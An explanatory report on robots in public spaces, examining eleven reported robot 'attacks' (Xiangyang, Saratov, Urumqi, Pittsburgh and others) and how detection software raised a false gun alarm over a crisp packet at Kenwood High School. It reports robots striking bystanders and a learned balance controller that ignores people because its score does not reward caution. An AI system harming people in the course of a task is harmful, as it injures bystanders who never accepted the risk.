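# Robots in Public Spaces: False Threat Detection and Unprompted Force

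## Robots among the public and their protective behaviours

Public-space robots move through places where anyone may walk, such as pavements, shops, stations, car parks and fairgrounds. Some steer themselves, people steer others remotely, and many combine the two. A factory can fence off a robot arm and train the few people who go near it, but a pavement has no fence. Most of the people on it, including toddlers and people walking dogs, are bystanders, meaning people near a robot who neither use it nor agreed to its risks.

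Designers therefore give these machines protective behaviours, which are automatic actions that prevent harm to the robot, to people or to property. These behaviours usually work, but each one starts or stops a heavy machine without human approval, so it can also hurt someone. The outcome of most concern is unprompted force, which is physical force that a robot uses without a person ordering it at that moment and without a real attack to justify it. Examples include a humanoid that hits a spectator while flinging out an arm to keep its balance, and a guard robot that shoves a man who was reaching for his car keys.

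### Which robots the public meets

Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). That figure, from a sample of 238 suppliers, overstates how many of these robots the public will encounter, because nearly half of them move goods, many inside warehouses and plants closed to the public.

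Humanoids, robots with a head, a torso and arms, get most of the attention, but nobody knows exactly how many there are. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, as The Standard reported in *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). China's industry ministry gave the highest number, more than 40,000 produced in China in six months, and expects over 100,000 for the whole year, according to Global Times (2026). Some of the spread may come from counting robots produced rather than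 shipped, but the head of a Chinese industry body gave the same 40,000 for shipments, as 廖 reported in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

Another part of the spread probably comes from disagreement over what counts as a humanoid robot. Xataka explained in *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* (2026) that Unitree, a manufacturer in Hangzhou, objects to its rival Agibot including robots with a human torso on a wheeled base. The dispute is commercial, but the distinction also matters for safety, because an ordinary wheeled base stays upright when its motors lose power and a two-legged robot does not.

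According to Counterpoint's breakdown, which Xataka also gives, 33.6% of the half-year's humanoid shipments went to entertainment and shows, and 19% to guiding people in public places. Another 27% went to data collection and research, and only 12.8% to manufacturing. So more than half of the humanoids, about 11,500 based on Counterpoint's total, went to jobs that put them in front of an audience or customers.

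The model that a bystander is most likely to meet is probably Unitree's G1. Unitree had built more than 11,000 of them by June 2026 and about 18,000 two-legged humanoids of all kinds by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Unitree lists the G1 at 1.32 metres tall and about 35 kilograms with its battery, roughly the build of a ten-year-old child, and sells it from $13,500. Unitree's launch announcement (2024) gave a height of 1.27 metres and a walking speed of about two metres a second. The International Federation of Robotics' count of about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 excludes the G1 because it starts at 1.40 metres. The knee motor of the basic model can exert a torque of 90 newton-metres. At the end of a lower leg about 30 centimetres long, that produces a push of some 300 newtons, the weight of a 30-kilogram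 load, not counting the effect of the foot's speed when it swings. On its product page, Unitree asks users to keep people at a safe distance from the robot.

Delivery robots are plainer and more numerous. Starship Technologies (2026) reports a fleet of more than 3,000 in eight countries. Its six-wheeled robots weigh 35 kilograms but travel at no more than 6 kilometres an hour, according to the Hindustan Times' *Robots could soon be delivering your pizza*. Serve Robotics, an American competitor, owns 2,000, but fleet size is a poor guide to how many robots the public encounters. Only 792 of Serve's were active on an average day in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Serve Robotics expands DoorDash deal, adds Grubhub post-Uber Split*.

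Patrol robots are much rarer. The International Federation of Robotics' *Weltweiter Boom bei Service-Robotern* (2025) reports that suppliers sold 3,100 search, rescue and security robots in 2024, three-quarters of them for security work. Some patrol robots are large, such as the K5, a wheeled model from the American company Knightscope that stands about 1.5 metres tall and weighs around 180 kilograms.

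Robotaxis are larger still and carry the most traffic. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). It operates in 13 American metropolitan areas (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026) and completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Finally, drones film events, carry parcels and watch over sites from the air. Like legged robots, they fall if they switch themselves off, and a drone lands on whatever is below it.

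### Four protective behaviours

Obstacle avoidance is the most familiar protective behaviour. A delivery robot that comes up behind a pram, for example, slows and steers round it. To do this, a robot needs a map of its surroundings, which many humanoids build with a depth camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. UNAM, Mexico's national university, describes one of its laboratory's humanoids using both sensors to map its surroundings and avoid obstacles as it moves. A robot can only avoid what its sensors detect, so one that swerves away from a pram can still hit a cyclist they missed.

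Balance recovery covers the automatic movements that keep a legged robot upright or bring it back to its feet. When someone nudges a humanoid from behind, for example, it throws one leg forward and swings its arms, much as a person would. The main sensor for this is inside the body, and neither it nor the joint encoders detect people. The G1 maintains balance with an inertial measurement unit, which registers tilt, rotation and acceleration, while encoders in each joint report position and torque, according to RoboStore's *Unitree G1 EDU Ultimate Technical Specifications*.

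Engineers often produce such movements by reinforcement learning. A program controls a simulated robot, gains points for staying up and loses them for falling, and over a very large number of attempts shifts towards the movements that earn the most points. Unitree described the G1 at its launch as based on this method. Engineers do not need to write rules such as "put the left foot out", but the program learns only what the score rewards. If the simulation contained no bystanders, a kick that saved the robot from falling scored the same whether or not it would have hit a person nearby.

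Whether it is safe for a robot to stop in public depends on where it is. Engineers call the condition a machine is meant to enter when something goes wrong its safe state. For a fixed machine in a factory, switching off is usually enough. Some robots in public also respond to trouble by stopping. A robotaxi halts when it detects a fault, and an attendant can cut a humanoid's motors by pressing a red button. But a delivery robot that fails halfway across a road is itself a hazard, so Starship fitted its robots with a simple back-up computer whose only purpose is to get a failed robot to the other side, the Hindustan Times reported. Waymo's stuck cars sometimes need police officers or firefighters to deal with them, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026).

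Unlike the other three behaviours, guarding against a threat requires the robot to respond to what a person seems to be doing. The mildest version is a patrol robot that detects someone in a closed car park at midnight, plays a warning and alerts a human guard. Few robots in public go beyond this. Police in Dublin, Ohio, ran a K5 with all-round cameras and an emergency call button in a parking garage for about a year, and it recorded no offences before the city retired it (Inc. Russia, 2026). Knightscope has 434 clients in 42 American states and sells its machines alongside licensed human guards, some of them armed (Knightscope, 2026). Other manufacturers offer products that repel people as well as warn them, and a person whose behaviour is misread by one of these can be struck.

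### From sensing to consequences

Any incident in which a robot touches a bystander can involve six steps: sensing, classification, choice of response, movement, contact and consequences. For example, a man carrying a folded umbrella in the rain might walk towards one of the more forceful kinds of guard robot.

The robot first senses the man through cameras and lidar, which record him as pixels and distances. Rain on a lens, glare or a pillar can spoil the data before any software processes it. Reflections and dust already disrupt humanoids' perception in factories, as Xinhua noted in *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

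Classification assigns the data to a category such as "person", "dog" or "weapon". The program that does this, a classifier, is nearly always trained on large numbers of labelled examples. It gives each label a confidence score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the system treats the label as true if the score is above a set threshold. If the umbrella scores 0.72 for "weapon", the system treats it as a weapon at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9. Unless someone has checked the scores against real outcomes and adjusted them to match, a score of 0.72 does not mean that 72 in every 100 such objects are weapons.

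Two errors are possible at this step. A false alarm is the detection of a threat where there is none, as with the umbrella. A miss is a failure to detect a threat, person or animal that is there. Lowering a given classifier's threshold reduces the number of real weapons it misses but increases false alarms from objects such as umbrellas. The severity of this trade-off depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all observed cases in which a real threat is present. That share may be very low in a place such as a garage with no recorded offence in a year.

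The system then chooses a response. It may follow a graduated response, a fixed order of steps from watching and warning up to force, each with its own condition. An error at this stage can do harm even when the label was correct. For example, a robot might correctly identify a kitchen knife that a man is carrying home from a shop, then wrongly shove him without first watching or warning him.

Then the motors turn the chosen response into movement, which can go wrong if a foot slips on a wet floor or an arm meant to block swings too far. Not all of a robot's movements come from the earlier steps. A scripted motion is a sequence recorded or programmed in advance, such as a dance or a kick, that the robot plays back when triggered. Unless the designers added a check for people, the robot will play it the same way in a crowded hall as in an empty one. Teleoperation is full or partial control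 of a robot by a person at a distance. The Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026) reports that Serve's delivery robots work mostly alone but get help from a remote pilot or a field worker when they get stuck or someone attacks them. People often control more of what humanoids do. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* notes that most of their impressive displays are pre-programmed or remotely controlled, and the International Federation of Robotics likewise finds that current uses often require a teleoperator. A remote operator can misjudge a distance, press the wrong button, or see the picture half a second late.

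Contact is a separate step because it depends on what the other party does. For example, a child might run into the robot's path after the arm has begun to move. A robot that detects unexpected resistance in its joints could then go limp or back off, if its designers programmed it to. Otherwise, its motors may push harder to reach their target position.

The harm a robot does when it strikes someone depends on its weight and speed, which part of the body it hits, and what is behind the person if they fall. A robot can also cause harm without contact. In Macau, a humanoid robot controlled by a man startled a woman so badly that she needed hospital treatment.

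### A judged threat and an unseen person

"The robot attacked someone" can describe two different events. In one, the robot's sensors registered a person, a classifier's threat score crossed the threshold, and the software selected force. This is all that "judging" someone a threat means for a machine. In the other, a limb was already moving for an unrelated reason, such as a dance step or a stumble, and hit a person who was in the way. No classifier had evaluated that person, and the robot's controller had not registered that anyone was there.

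A case from December 2025 looks like the second kind. A Unitree G1 kicked an engineer while imitating human movements in a test. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) classes this as an AI incident with injury. The entry describes an incorrect kicking action and mentions no judgement by the robot about the engineer.

A G1 may hit someone without having detected them, even though it carries lidar and a depth camera. Those sensors may feed the navigation software and have no connection to the program playing back a kick. To find out whether the robot mistook a person for a threat or used force without detecting one, an investigator needs its logs. These may show whether a person appeared in the sensor data, whether any threat classifier was running, and whether the command came from a script, a learned controller or a human operator.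 A video shows only the movement and contact, which can look identical in both cases.

In intermediate cases, a robot makes an error about a person without judging them to be a threat. For example, it may correctly detect someone as an obstacle to avoid but still hit them because it misjudged the distance or could not brake in time.

False threat detection and unprompted force need different remedies. If a robot mistakes a man's umbrella for a threat, retraining its classifier on many images of umbrellas may prevent the error. That retraining would not protect a spectator beside a dancing humanoid, who needs either more room or a robot that checks for people before it swings its arm.

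## What set off the reported attacks

Reporters and people posting clips online have described robots as attacking people, and lately as retaliating against them. The table covers eleven such incidents, from a toddler in a Californian shopping centre in 2016 to a drone at a conference in autumn 2026. None of them comes with evidence that the machine classified anyone as a threat. Where the cause is clear, a person was controlling the machine or it was copying a person.

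| Incident | Probable trigger | In control | Harm | Evidence on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto, July 2016: Knightscope K5 hits a toddler | Ordinary patrol movement | Probably the robot's own navigation | Swollen foot | Fair: the mother's account, no logs |
| Tianjin, February 2025: Unitree H1 moves at a festival-goer | Unknown | Unknown | No injury in reports | Very weak: one AI-written summary |
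| Xiangyang, November 2025: humanoid kicks a girl of five | Operator's mistake | A contractor's employee | Four lost teeth, three stitches | Good: the museum's own explanation |
| China, December 2025: Unitree G1 kicks its teleoperator | The man's own kick, which the robot copied | The man himself, through a motion-capture suit | Pain in the groin | Good: video and statements from uploader and maker |
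| Chengdu, February 2026: humanoid knocks down an elderly spectator | Unknown departure from its path | Unknown | Bruising | Weak |
| Macau, March 2026: humanoid startles a woman | Operator's test or promotion | A man in his fifties | Hospital treatment, no contact | Strong: police statement |
| Shaanxi, March 2026: dancing humanoid hits a child's face | Dance routine | Probably a script | Facial injury | Weak |
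| Urumqi, Xinjiang, June 2026: G1 kicks a boy | Martial-arts routine | Probably the park's manager | Blow to the abdomen, no serious injury | Fair: parents and press, no official finding |
| Saratov, September 2026: humanoid kicks and punches after a push | Probably a staged or hand-triggered routine | Unknown | No injury in reports | Weak: footage from the shop itself |
| China, September 2026: humanoid kicks a remote from an engineer's hands | Unknown | The engineer, at least in part | No injury | Weak: reports conflict |
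| Pittsburgh, autumn 2026: G1 kicks a hopping drone | Probably a demonstration kick | Unknown | No injury or damage in reports | Weak: video, no company comment |

### Robots under human control

The best-understood case is the G1 that kicked an engineer in December 2025. Lam (2025), in *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*, explains that the man was wearing a motion-capture suit, which turns the wearer's movements into commands for the robot. He tried a martial-arts kick while he and the robot were facing the same way. The robot made the same kick and hit him in the groin. When he doubled up in pain, the robot did too, which is what a copying program would do and is hard to explain as self-defence.

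The man who uploaded the video blamed a delay in the system, which he expected later versions to cut to about a tenth of a second. A shorter delay probably would not have protected the engineer, who needed more distance from the robot. If the robot was standing behind him and within reach, even an instant copy of his kick would have hit him. Unitree replied that it had supplied only the hardware and that the buyer had written the combat program.

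The worst injury of the eleven also came from a robot with an operator. In November 2025 a humanoid performing at the science museum in Xiangyang, in Hubei province, raised its leg and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. A manager at the company that ran the show said the robot was a Unitree product. One museum official said the operator, posted there by a technology company, was still in training. The family has repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, but nobody has produced them. The museum's admission of human error deserves some weight, but the operator worked for a contractor, so the museum was also shifting blame away from itself.

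The Xinjiang case is less certain. On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a G1 was giving a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi's botanical garden. It moved forward along a carpet as it punched and kicked, then turned and kicked a boy of about six, according to *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026). Another boy pulled him back, and the robot stopped and retreated. The mother of the boy who was kicked later said he was all right.

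Liberty Times' *中國兒童節驚魂！* (2026), a summary of Chinese press reports, states that the park's manager was operating the robot at the time. RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, reports that the parents said staff were controlling it. Both accounts may come from the same family, so they should not be counted as independent evidence. They are also compatible with a scripted kick, in which the operator chooses when the robot kicks and the script determines where its foot goes.

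Nobody in authority has explained the kick. The parents went to the police, who dealt with the matter. The newspaper Dahe Daily got no answers from the park or the city department that runs it. The park posted videos of the robot wearing a sign that blamed its master, the legendary martial artist Zhang Sanfeng.

Of the reported attacks, the one in Macau was the mildest and has the strongest evidence. According to the police statement that CBS News quotes, a woman was looking at her phone when she noticed a humanoid robot behind her, and it never touched her. The video could pass for a confrontation because it shows her shouting at the robot while it waves its arms at her. The operator told officers that he was conducting a test and planned to use the robot to promote his business. The police reminded him to be careful, did not seize the robot, and said that the woman had not pressed charges.

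### Cases with no established cause

In March 2026 a humanoid robot dancing in a shopping mall in Shaanxi province hit a child in the face with its arm. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) reports that the robot failed to detect the child and continued its routine. Continuing the routine suggests a script that took no account of people. The claim that it "failed to detect" the child is less certain, because it implies that the robot was checking for people, and it may not have been running any program to do so.

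A month earlier, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path during a performance in a Chengdu plaza and moved into the crowd. It knocked down an elderly person in the front row, who suffered soft-tissue bruising, 中国新闻周刊 reported. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) attributes the collision to a malfunction. A malfunction is plausible, but a slip on the floor or a wrong command from an operator could look the same.

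There is even less evidence about a Unitree H1, a larger humanoid, at a festival in Tianjin in February 2025. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* describes the robot as attacking a visitor who had held out a hand to shake. It mentions "a programming or sensor error" but doesn't say who found one, and it doesn't mention any injury. The robot may have stumbled, followed a scripted movement or been controlled by an operator, and the summary contains no evidence that favors one of these explanations over the others.

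Accounts of a kick in China in September 2026 disagree about what the robot was doing. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* describes a public show in which an engineer stood beside the robot and operated it remotely. He stepped away from one kick, but a second sent the remote flying. He picked it up and regained control, and the show ended with a martial-arts bow. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) instead describes a test of a Chinese Academy of Sciences robot that was supposed to mimic human movements. That detail may have been included by mistake from the motion-capture case nine months earlier. The developers have not announced a cause. The kicks and the bow could have been part of one routine that the engineer was standing too close to.

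In the 2016 case, a Knightscope K5 security robot at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto knocked over a 16-month-old boy and ran over his right foot, which swelled but did not break. *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016) quotes his mother as saying that the robot hit his head and "did not stop and it kept moving forward". She also said a guard had told her that the same robot had hurt another child days before. In a statement, Knightscope's chief executive was thankful that there were no serious injuries but gave no cause. A threat judgement might seem more likely in this case because the K5 is a guard robot.

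In *Mall security bot knocks down toddler, breaks Asimov's first law of robotics*, Perlongo (2016) framed the event with Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. The K5 was designed to alert the authorities to people such as shoplifters, so if it had mistaken the boy for an intruder, its intended response would have been an alert. The mother's account suggests that the robot failed to detect a small child low down in front of it, though it may have detected him and braked too late.

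### The drone in Pittsburgh

A Unitree G1 robot wearing a helmet and boxing gloves kicked a Hopcopter out of the demonstration area in the exhibition at IROS, a large international robotics conference. The conference took place in Pittsburgh from 27 September to 1 October 2026. The Hopcopter is a four-rotor drone that alternates between flying and hopping on a springy leg. Neither Unitree nor HopTo Technology, which develops the drone, has commented, and there are no reports of injury or damage.

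Libero's *Pericolo o scena organizzata?* treats the drone as an obstacle that the robot removed by force. According to the article, a robot among people should instead slow down, stop or go round an obstacle. The robot also moved the danger, because the drone flew unpredictably into space that visitors were using. The episode would have been much less funny if a trolley, an animal or a visitor's foot had been in the same spot.

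In the other account, the drone strayed into a kick that the robot would have made anyway. Jauns.lv's *roboti sāk karot savā starpā?*, citing the Italian newspaper La Repubblica, reports that the G1 was showing off its fighting skills and that the drone came too close just as the robot performed a high kick.

The second reading is more likely because the gloves and helmet fit a robot in the middle of a fighting display, which would include high kicks whether or not a drone was nearby. The obstacle reading requires more assumptions, namely that the robot detected the drone, identified it as an obstacle, and had software that could respond to obstacles by kicking. Libero concedes that the footage cannot show whether the kick came from an operator, an autonomous choice or a balance reflex.

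Autonomy is now plausible for this model, though. On 7 September 2026, three weeks before the conference, Unitree released videos of a G1 sparring with a person without remote control. Exame's *Robô humanoide da Unitree 'vê o futuro' e luta boxe sem controle* (2026) describes a program that continually predicts the opponent's next move and uses those predictions to plan punches, kicks and dodges. There is no evidence that the Pittsburgh robot was running a similar program, but if it was, it might have responded to a hopping drone as it would to an opponent, which would be close to a false alarm.

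Some people at the conference regarded the kick as only a minor accident at a research event. At another stand, the startup RoboParty invited visitors to push and kick a humanoid to see how fast it recovered. Libero objects that those visitors expected the contact, whereas nobody watching the G1 could have predicted its kick. This objection holds under either explanation of what caused the kick.

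### The push in Saratov

The Saratov video comes closest to the popular idea of a robot that hits back. In it, a man at the electronics shop Volga Store offers his hand to a humanoid that the shop calls Syoma and presents as a "technical consultant". The robot does not take it, and he pushes its shoulder. The robot then takes up a fighting stance and kicks and punches while employees try to hold it. Charter97's *Видеохит* (2026) reports that it stopped only when an employee got behind it and pressed the power button on its back.

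If the push caused the fight, the robot's software may have judged the push to be an attack and selected a fighting response. Alternatively, the robot may have been trying to recover its balance. Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, points out that a disturbed sensor or a wrong estimate of direction could keep a pushed humanoid moving towards a person.

Balance recovery explains the footage poorly, though it could account for a stagger and perhaps one wild swing. According to Kiến Thức's own description, the robot swayed, stopped briefly and only then moved towards the man. A robot that has stopped swaying has little left to correct, and a fighting stance followed by several kicks looks more like a combat routine.

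According to Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store*, an employee in a black shirt appeared to touch the robot's back after the push, just before it began to fight. The touch may have set the robot off, or he may have pressed a button that started a fight mode. He could also have been steadying the robot after the push.

The article traced the clip to the shop's Instagram account and concluded that it was probably staged, though not AI-generated. Its main evidence was that a woman behind the desk seemed untroubled by the brawl and that the shop had already posted many comic videos of the robot. Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* adds that these include a series about Syoma going on a date. In an announcement that reads like an advertisement, the shop said that the robot was undergoing an "emotion reboot" and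 that the customer had escaped with a slight fright and perhaps a new iPhone.

None of this proves that the incident was staged, since a shop that jokes about its robot all year might also joke about a real accident to play it down. But the shop had an obvious motive to stage it, controlled the cameras, and is the source of both the footage and the story. Aktuálně.cz leaves open a technical fault, a badly programmed reaction, remote control and a prearranged scene. The last two seem the most likely, and could easily both be true. *Un robot umanoid era să ia la bătaie clienții unui magazin* notes that nothing in the recording shows that the robot registered the push as an attack.

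### Inferring a cause from a video

A push followed by a kick looks like cause and effect because that is how a fight between people starts. Yet a clip only helps to decide between two explanations if one of them makes the footage more likely than the other. In terms of probability:

odds after the clip = odds before × (probability of the footage if A is true ÷ probability of the footage if B is true)

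The robot in Saratov may have judged someone to be a threat, or a person may have triggered a fight routine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the odds of a threat judgement start at 1 to 20, because most humanoids run on scripts or remote control. A kick after a push is about equally likely under both explanations, since anyone staging revenge would start with a provocation, so it leaves the odds at 1 to 20. A hand on the robot's back just before the stance is stronger evidence. If that has a probability of 0.1 under a threat judgement and 0.5 under a triggered routine, the odds fall to 1 to 100.

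Videos also leave out the person holding the remote, and often the minutes before the contact. Earlier footage from Urumqi might show the same kick several times with nobody in the way. People share the most violent-looking clips, so a collection of viral clips is a poor sample of what robots do.

The wording used to describe these clips suggests a motive. One Reddit post about the Urumqi kick said the robot went "rogue". *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) has a subheading in which engineers say the robot was functioning "as intended", but the article quotes no engineer.

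Infobae, which listed several of these episodes, rejects the idea that robots decide to attack and blames technical faults or programming errors instead. This explanation is better, but it goes beyond the evidence, because robots with no faults could have caused three of the reported incidents. In the December 2025 case, the robot did what the copying program was meant to do. In Macau, a man who wanted the robot there was controlling it, and in Xiangyang, the museum blamed the operator. Infobae's list also includes an industrial robot that pinned an engineer at Tesla's Texas factory, where, according to an official report, someone had forgotten to switch off one of three machines.

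### The quality of incident databases

Databases that collect such cases reproduce these problems and sometimes add to them. The OECD's monitor gathers news articles and adds a summary and a classification, both marked as AI-generated. Its Saratov entry, *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store*, counts the event as an incident on the grounds that the robot's behaviour caused it, whether the machine was autonomous or remotely controlled. This is a defensible way to count harm, but the resulting count is useless for finding out how often robots misjudge people. The entry does not mention possible staging, and it lists physical injury as a type of harm although Kiến Thức found no report of an injury.

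The labels can also mislead researchers in a less obvious way. The monitor lists "recognition/object detection" as the AI system's task in both the Saratov and Tianjin cases, although there is no evidence that recognition played any part in either case. A search of the database for robots that misread a person would therefore return both. The monitor's summary of the December 2025 kick also includes a warning about "AI-driven robots malfunctioning", although the robot's copying had worked.

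The AI Incident Database, which has human editors, is more careful. Its entry on the Urumqi kick, *Incident 1536*, identifies the robot only as a likely G1 and states that the exact cause was not established. But the entry also relies on press reports. It links five, which are not independent confirmations, because one is an article about insuring robots and several draw on the same family's video and statements. The number of reports doesn't indicate severity either, since the database links 27 for the incident in which a K5 left a toddler with a swollen foot.

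Neither database can give a rate of harm, because nobody counts the performances and patrols that pass without incident.

### Records that would settle the open cases

None of the published accounts of these eleven incidents draws on a robot's logs. For Pittsburgh, a few seconds of them would probably be enough, because each explanation would leave a different trace:

- A scripted kick would appear as a motion file that started before the drone came near, and the foot would follow the same path as in earlier shows.
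- An operator's kick would follow a button press on the remote.
- A balance reflex would follow a sudden tilt in the inertial sensor.
- A forceful response to the drone would require the drone to appear in the robot's sensor data first, and then a command that used its position.

The same records would show what started the fight in Saratov, and the inertial sensor data should also show the push. If someone started the fight by pressing a button, the robot was not retaliating. If a program started it in response to the push, Saratov would be the first of these cases in which a machine responded to a supposed attack. Even without the logs, the shop could help by releasing the uncut footage from all its cameras and naming the robot's model, which would show whether its software had a fight mode.

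In the Urumqi case, the remote's log could confirm whether the manager chose the kick, and the police may already have a statement from him. For Shaanxi, investigators would need to find out whether any program that checks for people was running during the dance. For Chengdu, they would need to compare the planned path with the commands the robot received. In the K5 case, the distance readings from just before contact would show whether the sensors detected the boy at all. Even the basic facts of the Tianjin case rest on one summary, so obtaining the full-length video would be a first step.

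## How a harmless object or animal is classified as a threat

The clearest records of a machine mistaking a harmless person for a threat come from American schools, where software searches footage from fixed security cameras for guns. In October 2025 one such system raised a false alarm over a teenager with a packet of crisps, and police officers drew their guns and handcuffed him. The cameras cannot use force themselves, but a guard robot would rely on similar software.

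### From the image to the alarm

SafeGuard ASF, guard software for the Unitree G1, is a useful example because its developers have published the whole chain of steps. Canh, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGuard ASF*, describe a system for "dark factories", plants that run without people, which they tested mostly in simulation. A first program, the detector, draws a box round anything in the camera image that it labels as a person. A second program turns the picture inside the box into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that describes the person's appearance, and compares it with the stored embeddings of authorised staff. The measure is cosine similarity:

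similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, treated as arrows in 512-dimensional space. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software's threshold for a match is 0.7. Someone who matches nobody on file triggers an alert if they are in a restricted zone outside permitted hours. The robot is then meant to walk over and challenge the person aloud, while human guards decide whether to intervene.

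No step in this chain measures danger. The system classifies an employee in a new coat who scores 0.66 against their own file as an intruder, but it would not flag a thief who works there. That may be tolerable in a plant that should be empty. In a public space, almost everyone would fail the identity check, so a guard robot would need a classifier for weapons or behaviour instead, which can go wrong in more ways.

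Errors can begin in the sensors. When Canh and colleagues moved from simulation to a real G1 robot, changing light and reflective surfaces disturbed its depth measurements. On a street, a shop window could make the robot measure a passer-by's distance incorrectly, so that someone walking past appears to be walking towards it.

Lidar also has gaps. *Harness Robotic OS* (Yan, Heng and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that patrols a housing estate. Its lidar can under-represent objects that are low, thin or partly hidden, so the robot also uses a pair of cameras to estimate depth. If the lidar's 16 beams cover 30 degrees from top to bottom, a common arrangement, neighbouring beams are 2 degrees apart, which leaves a gap of about 35 centimetres at ten metres. A cat could stand in that gap, and a dog might reflect too few points to distinguish it from a bag.

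The detector then has to find people in the sensor data, which is harder with a partial view. SafeGuard's failures came mainly from missed detections when something blocked much of the view or the light was extreme. A partial view can also cause a false alarm. If a hand covers most of a phone, the image lacks the features that would identify it as a phone and shows only a dark object sticking out of a fist.

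When these programs are chained together, a single error by the detector can cause an animal to be classified as a threat. If SafeGuard's detector correctly labels a dog, or ignores it, the system does not run the identity check on it. But the detector might label a dog standing on its hind legs against a fence as a person, since that pose may be rare in the training images. The identity check cannot correct this error, because no employee's embedding is likely to resemble a dog's, so the dog would count as an unauthorised person. Canh and colleagues give no results for animals, so their figures cannot be used to estimate how often this would happen.

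Tracking software links the boxes from successive images into a path for each person or animal, then uses the path to estimate speed and direction. If two people cross behind a pillar, a tracker can swap them, making a man who was strolling appear to charge. Many trackers predict the next position by assuming smooth movement, which works fairly well for pedestrians but badly for a dog that darts, stops and doubles back. A tracker may also lose an animal that keeps still. Yan and colleagues' robot deletes uncertain observations from its local map if the sensors do not detect them again. This is sensible for a passing shadow, but it could also remove a dog lying behind a bench from the map.

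Finally, a classifier assigns a label such as "weapon" or "attack". Many classifiers can only choose from a fixed list. If the list includes "rifle" and "umbrella" but not "clarinet", the classifier labels a clarinet as whichever of the two it resembles more. The score for that wrong label may still be high, because it only measures how well the object fits the labels on the list.

Gestures are even harder to classify because their meaning depends on what happens next. A person raising an arm may be about to wave, throw something or strike, and these movements can look alike for the first few tenths of a second. A program trained on staged attacks may have had few examples of someone reaching out to pat a robot, which people often do in public.

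### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County, Maryland, has a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert, whose software searches images from 9,500 school cameras for guns, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends for a lift home after football practice. He was holding a bag of Doritos with "two hands and one finger out", as quoted in Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn’t the Perfect Solution* (2025).

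Omnilert's spokesman blamed the false alarm on the lighting, the colouring of the crisp packet and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated, concluded that the software had responded to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip, and had not flagged the packet. If the inspector general is right, the software would have needed training on many pictures of hands holding small, harmless things, and more pictures of crisp packets would not have prevented the alarm.

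People then checked the image several times. Omnilert's own reviewers approved it first, and the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, according to the students' legal complaint, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* summarises. The rest of the sequence comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

- At 7:04 p.m. the alert went out for review.
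- By 7:06 two school safety officials and a police liaison officer had looked at it and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station because it was after hours.
- At 7:23 the first officer arrived, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

At least six police cars came. The complaint alleges that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

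The principal's role is disputed. School officials say she did not know about the cancellation. The inspector general found that anyone enlarging the image on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling the alert, which makes the officials' account plausible. The students sued in November 2026, and their lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The suit also claims that the responding officers had the image but did not study it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these claims.

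In either version, a doubtful image that three people had already rejected became a definite statement about a weapon as it passed from one person to the next. A robot could make a similar error if one of its programs clears a person after a second program has copied the old label.

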